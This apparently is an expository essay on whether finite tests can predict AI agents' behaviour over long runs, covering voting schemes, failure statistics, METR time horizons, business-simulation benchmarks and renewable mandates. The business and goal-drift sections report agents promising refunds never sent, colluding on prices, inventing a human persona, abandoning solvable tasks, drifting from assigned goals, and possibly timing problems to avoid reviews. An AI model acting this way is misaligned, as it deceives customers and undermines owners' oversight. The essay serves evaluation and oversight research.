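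In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting instead of a check. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than about six disks.

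Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call includes only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. The right one then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^*k*).

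The table shows the resulting chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required | 99% accuracy per answer | 99.9% accuracy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and MAKER made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes. If each vote is 99 per cent accurate, a lead of four gives at least a 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps, and a lead of seven is enough for a trillion.

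The steps have to be small because two answers that each covered many moves would rarely match, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per answer. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when models did many additions in one turn.

MAKER also had advantages that most real tasks don't offer. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and it was easy to tell whether two answers agreed. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, because otherwise voting makes errors more likely. If the right answer comes up 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer comes up the other 60 per cent, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23 per cent of the time.

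Errors also have to be largely independent between answers. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds to decide. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors.

Even under ideal conditions, requiring a fixed lead in votes leaves the same chance of failure at every step. With 99.9 per cent accuracy and a lead of three, that chance is about one in a billion, so half of all runs would fail within about 690 million steps. For an endless run, the lead has to keep growing. Suppose accuracy is 99 per cent, and the required lead is four votes for the first million steps and rises by one each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The chances of failure at each step then add up to about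 1.1 per cent, so the system has almost a 99 per cent chance of never making a mistake. But if it ever reaches a step at which most answers share the same error, it will probably fail there, and a larger lead makes failure at that step more likely.

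## What can finite tests show about unbounded operation?

MAKER made more than a million correct moves in a row, but we can't tell from that record alone what it would do at a later move. Policies that differ only after a test ends give the same results during it, as "press at stage 1,001" and "never press" do in a 1,000-stage test. A test also covers very few of the histories possible within its length. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each stage, a run of 100 stages has 10^100 possible sequences of observations. We therefore need an assumption beyond the test results to predict a long run from a shorter one.

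### Assumptions that connect tested stages to later ones

Some assumptions would make a finite test conclusive. Suppose the agent and its environment are deterministic and together have only *K* possible configurations. Some configuration must then recur within *K* + 1 stages, and from that point the run repeats forever. An observer who can see the full configuration only has to watch until the first repetition.

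But *K* can be huge. With ten bits of memory, an agent can count to 1,023, which is enough to carry out the policy "press at stage 1,001". Each additional bit doubles the number of stages the observer may have to watch. An agent that keeps a text record of a few thousand words has more possible configurations than anyone could ever observe.

When chance plays a part, people who extrapolate usually rely on one or more of these assumptions:

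| Assumption | Meaning | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The odds of what happens next depend on the present state and action, whatever the date | Compare early and late stages, and runs from different months |
| Finitely many recurring states | The agent keeps returning to the same situations | Count how often it meets a new one |
| Mixing | The starting position stops mattering after a while | Start runs in very different situations and see how soon their statistics match |
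| Constant hazard | An agent that hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail at every stage | Compare hazard rates at different stages of the same kind of task |

In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to make the second check precise and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If observations are independent, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Suppose testers record 10,000 situations, and 50 kinds of situation come up only once. Then about one in 200 later situations will be of a kind that nobody has seen the agent handle, or about five over another 1,000 stages.

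Mixing is harder to check. An agent might have a good mode and a bad mode, and switch between them with probability 1 in 100,000 at each stage. In the long run, it would spend half its time in each. But if it starts a 1,000-stage test in the good mode, it has a 99 per cent chance of staying there throughout. Starting tests from different situations doesn't help if nobody knows how to start the agent in the bad mode.

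The four checks can reveal only changes that happen during the test, so the designer needs some other reason to expect later stages to resemble the tested ones. For example, if the owner restarts the agent and erases its memory every 100 stages, the agent begins stage 101 in the same state as stage 1, although its surroundings may have changed.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs of 100 steps without failing. If its hazard rate is a constant *h*, the probability of this result is (1 − *h*)^30,000, which is 5 per cent when *h* is about 1 in 10,000. The probability would be lower if *h* were higher, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that *h* is at most about 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the *rule of three*, because the bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

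With that hazard rate, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps and a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of failing within 10,000. The perfect test record is therefore compatible with an agent that usually fails within 10,000 steps. To show with the same confidence that the chance of failure over some period is at most 1 per cent, the tests must include about 300 times as many clean steps as the period. A million steps of operation would require about 300 million clean test steps, and no finite number would be enough for an endless run.

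Without the assumption of a constant hazard rate, the record shows only that the chance of failing within the first 100 steps is at most 1 per cent. The agent might still fail at step 101 every time, perhaps because its memory is full by then.

The runs also have to be independent and typical of what the agent will face. If testers run each of ten situations thirty times, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, they have only ten independent observations. They can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent fails in at most 26 per cent of situations.

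Calculating how likely the agent is to fail, given its record, requires an initial belief about *h*. If all values between 0 and 1 seem equally likely at first, the chance of surviving another *m* steps after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). This approaches zero as *m* grows, so the agent's chance of never failing is zero. After 30,000 clean steps, it has a 75 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000 and a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 30,000.

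If the observer instead starts with a 50 per cent belief that the agent can never fail, and otherwise has the same belief about *h*, then after the same 30,000 steps the odds that it will never fail are 30,001 to 1. Given the same test results, whether the observer considers endless success impossible or almost certain depends only on the initial belief.

### Judging one policy from another's record

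An owner may have years of records from an old policy and want to predict how a new one would do before switching to it. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The traditional method, *importance sampling*, gives each recorded run a weight, which is higher if the new policy would have been more likely to produce that run. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If b is the old policy and π the new one, the weight is

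[π(a₁ | history) / b(a₁ | history)] × [π(a₂ | history) / b(a₂ | history)] × …

with one factor for each stage.

Multiplying so many factors makes the weights vary widely even when the policies are similar. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each factor is then 1.2 or 0.8. After *T* stages, the weights have an expected value of 1 and a variance of 1.04^*T* − 1, which is about 50 for 100 stages and about 10¹⁷ for 1,000. To estimate the average weight with a standard error of 0.1, we would need about 5,000 runs of 100 stages or 10¹⁹ runs of 1,000. A typical run of 1,000 stages has a weight of about a billionth, so the estimate depends on extremely rare runs that the record probably doesn't contain.

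Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that the variance may have no limit for endless runs. They avoid the long product by weighting individual states instead of whole runs. A policy's average reward depends only on how often it visits each state in the long run and what it does there, so each recorded stage needs only two factors, one for the action and one for the state. The state factor, *w*, is the share of time the new policy would spend in that state divided by the share the old policy spent there.

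*w* is hard to find without running the new policy. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has always cleaned when its battery was full and, when it was low, chosen at random with equal odds whether to dock. In its record, the battery was full 62.5 per cent of the time and low 37.5 per cent. The owner wants to know what would happen if it always docked when the battery was low.

Under the new policy, the battery is low only in the hour after the robot cleans on a full battery, and then with probability 0.3. In the long run, the share of time with a low battery must equal the share of arrivals there:

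0.375 × *w*(low) = 0.3 × 0.625 × *w*(full).

So *w*(low) is half of *w*(full). The weighted shares must also add up to 1, which gives *w*(full) = 1.23 and *w*(low) = 0.62. Docking earns nothing, so the estimated average reward is 0.625 × 1.23 × 1 = 0.77, the correct figure for the docking robot. The calculation uses only numbers from the old policy's record, and no stage gets a weight above 1.23, however long that record is.

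When there are too many states to solve for each ratio separately, Liu and colleagues represent *w* by a formula with adjustable parameters. Their algorithm searches for the pattern of states in which weighted arrivals and weighted time differ most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that difference.

The method needs several of the assumptions in the table. The environment must stay the same, and the run must settle into stable frequencies. The record must include everything in the state that affects what happens next. The old policy must also have visited every state that the new one would visit and tried every action that the new one would take. If the robot's battery never ran flat under the old policy, the record can't show what happens when it does.

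Language-model agents often don't meet the requirement that states recur, because their decisions can depend on everything in a growing text record. If the whole record is the state, no state occurs twice, so there are no long-run frequencies to estimate.

Later researchers relaxed some of the other requirements, although none of their methods can make up for missing experience. In 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues showed how to estimate these ratios without knowing the old policy's probabilities. Nathan Kallus and Masatoshi Uehara combined the ratios with estimates of future reward, so the result can be accurate even if one of the two is wrong. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a discounted version of the ratio to estimate how much better one action is than another, which helps to improve a policy as well as evaluate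 it.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Researchers therefore usually test language-model agents by running them. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which supplied most of the data for the earlier hazard-rate estimates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates an agent's 50 per cent time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The agent then gets six independent tries at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

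According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people or programs could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

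Running an agent continuously may still mean relying on it for a thousand one-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours. If such an agent had six unrelated tasks of that length every day, and an 80 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all six on only 26 per cent of days. The horizon doesn't measure how much harm the failures would do or indicate whether one day's mistakes would spoil the next day's work.

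METR's tasks also differ from most real work in ways that matter for long runs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That seems too harsh, since the horizon lets us compare different models on the same tasks. But he is right that the benchmark is limited for judging an agent that can ruin a long run with one mistake.

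#### Running out of long tasks

Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using, which contained few long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". If an agent succeeds at almost every task in the suite, the suite lacks the longer tasks needed to estimate the length at which the agent's success rate would fall to 50 per cent.

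Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still improve exponentially, but the models do worse when a task requires judgement. In one task, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The newer models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

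Longer tasks take longer to test, and testers often have limited access to a new model. METR had ten business days and used five tasks for the evaluation described in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026), so it couldn't have observed an agent's thirtieth day of operation.

#### How solid are the numbers?

Two reanalyses suggest that the horizons are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for an AI barely changed with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

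*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37.

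Results on everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing certain code for running models.

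Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to calculate 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between the horizons on these real tasks and those expected from METR's benchmark. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, and an experienced employee may be up to ten times faster.

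Forecasts based on the horizon extrapolate from one model to the next. In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* projected that the trend would reach tasks of 167 working hours, about a month, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even if that forecast is right, it covers only finite tasks that represent a month of human work. A trend across models can't support a prediction of how one agent will behave after a year of continuous operation, which requires extrapolating from the agent's earlier stages to its later ones.

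### Agents that run businesses

A simulated business is closer to continuous operation, because the agent's orders and promises affect what it can do much later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a single vending machine. An agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods by email and set prices over a run of up to about 2,000 messages. Each task is easy on its own, and the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing all of them.

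Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, about $2,200 in money and goods over five runs. A human who tried the simulation once made about $840. But the model's worst run finished below the starting $500. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't stock the machine. It searched for emergency contacts, declared the business closed, and sent urgent complaints when the daily fee continued. The simulation had no way to close the business, and the agent had given up on a problem it could have solved by waiting for the delivery. The breakdowns showed no clear connection to when the model's memory of recent text filled up.

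Five runs are enough to show that such a collapse can happen, but too few to estimate precisely how often. If all five had gone well, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of a collapse in any one run would still have been 45 per cent.

Researchers have since built many variations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks in which agents run an online store, a cross-border shop or a supermarket. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete with one machine each. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that Vending-Bench 2 adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, but because language models play these suppliers, no two runs are quite alike. YC-Bench simulates a year at a startup whose clients follow fixed rules, which makes results reproducible but leaves out negotiation with suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* has up to four online stores that share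 a warehouse, and is designed to combine negotiation with reproducible results.

These benchmarks mostly judge an agent by how much money it accumulates. That score can rise while the agent's conduct gets worse. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record of about $8,000 in the one-year version. The model had also promised customers refunds that it never sent, and had agreed on prices with competitors in the Arena.

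A simulated year also has a last day, and an agent that knows the date should stop replacing stock shortly before it, just as the robot vacuum should clean on a low battery in its last hour. It can then score higher than an agent that leaves the business in good order. Ending each run at a random time would remove the incentive to prepare for a particular date, but would also make scores vary more.

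#### A real shop

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into repeated discounts. When someone questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April it also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after about a day, and Anthropic couldn't fully explain why.

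In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which newer models and better software largely ended the weeks with losses. Anthropic gave much of the credit to simple procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop also got an AI manager, but it approved requests for leniency far more often than it refused them, and Anthropic thought the business might have improved in spite of the manager. Employees could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals.

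Real customers tried things that a designer might not have thought to simulate, so a deployment like this is a good way to find new kinds of failure. It can't give a useful estimate of how often they happen, because it was a single run in an unusual office and its operators kept changing the system.

### Does the agent keep its goal?

An agent can also keep working but slowly stop pursuing what its owner asked for. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this *goal drift* in a simulated stock market. They gave each agent a goal in its initial instructions and then pressured it towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and longer records made the models more likely to continue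 whatever pattern they had been following.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, most of which resisted the pressure well. But when the experimenters started a run with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of the same models continued in the wrong direction. Models similarly make more mistakes after seeing a record full of errors. Testing an agent only from a fresh start may therefore be misleading, because an agent that rarely begins to drift may not correct itself once it does.

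These tests are short compared with the business simulations, such as Vending-Bench, where a run can use more than 20 million tokens. They also require the tester to know which goal to look for. A gradual change may not show in any single action. In July 2026, OpenAI described judging sequences of an agent's actions as well as single ones.

### Renewing permission at intervals

Since no test can cover an endless run, an owner might never authorise the agent to run indefinitely. Under a *renewable mandate*, the agent runs for a fixed number of stages and must then stop unless the owner renews its permission. Before each renewal, the owner tests the agent again and examines what it has done.

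If each mandate lasts only as long as the tests, the owner only has to predict behaviour over that period. If the agent also restarts with an empty memory each time, the early stages of each mandate resemble the tested ones. The agent stops by default when a mandate ends, so nobody has to notice a problem to end the run.

But "renew if the agent passes" is also a policy, with one stage per mandate. If nothing limits the number of renewals, the owner's policy can fail in the same ways as the agent's.

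Suppose each mandate lasts 100 steps and the owner requires 300 clean test runs before every renewal. Passing those tests is still consistent with a 1 per cent chance of failure in the next mandate. Over 100 mandates, that could again compound to a 63 per cent chance of failure. To keep the total bounded, the owner would have to accept less risk each time. Halving the accepted risk at every renewal would keep the total below 2 per cent, but the number of clean runs required would double each time and exceed 150,000 by the tenth mandate.

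The owner could use the agent's own record instead. Suppose the chance of failure is the same in every mandate, and all values of that chance seemed equally likely at first. After *n* clean mandates, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(*n* + 2). This falls with each clean mandate, reaching 1 per cent after 98, so each renewal is easier to justify than the one before. But this is the same slowly falling hazard rate that made eventual failure certain for a single agent, so an owner who keeps renewing will eventually see a failure with probability 1.

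Renewals can also hide slow decline. If the owner compares the agent's performance only with that of the previous mandate and tolerates a 1 per cent drop each time, performance can fall to 37 per cent of its original level after 100 renewals. With button A, the owner may renew an agent that hasn't pressed yet because it could still press during the next mandate. The same reasoning applies at every renewal, so the owner may keep renewing an agent that never presses.

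The owner can prevent both by carrying information from one renewal to the next. They can detect the decline by comparing the agent's current performance with its original performance, and the delay by setting a limit of ten renewals without a press. A running total of accepted risk shows when the owner has accepted as much as was tolerable overall. Like deadlines, these limits are arbitrary, and they work only if the owner doesn't raise them whenever they are reached.

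A predictable review also gives an agent that benefits from being renewed a reason to delay problems until after the review date. For example, a shop could skip maintenance until its permission is renewed. Unannounced reviews make this harder.

Mandates must also be short enough for the owner to tolerate the worst that could happen before the next review. An agent that can delete every backup in one stage could do so during the first mandate, so such actions need separate limits, like those a shield enforces. For an agent that can't safely stop, such as the module that keeps a robot upright, the owner also needs a replacement ready before the mandate expires.
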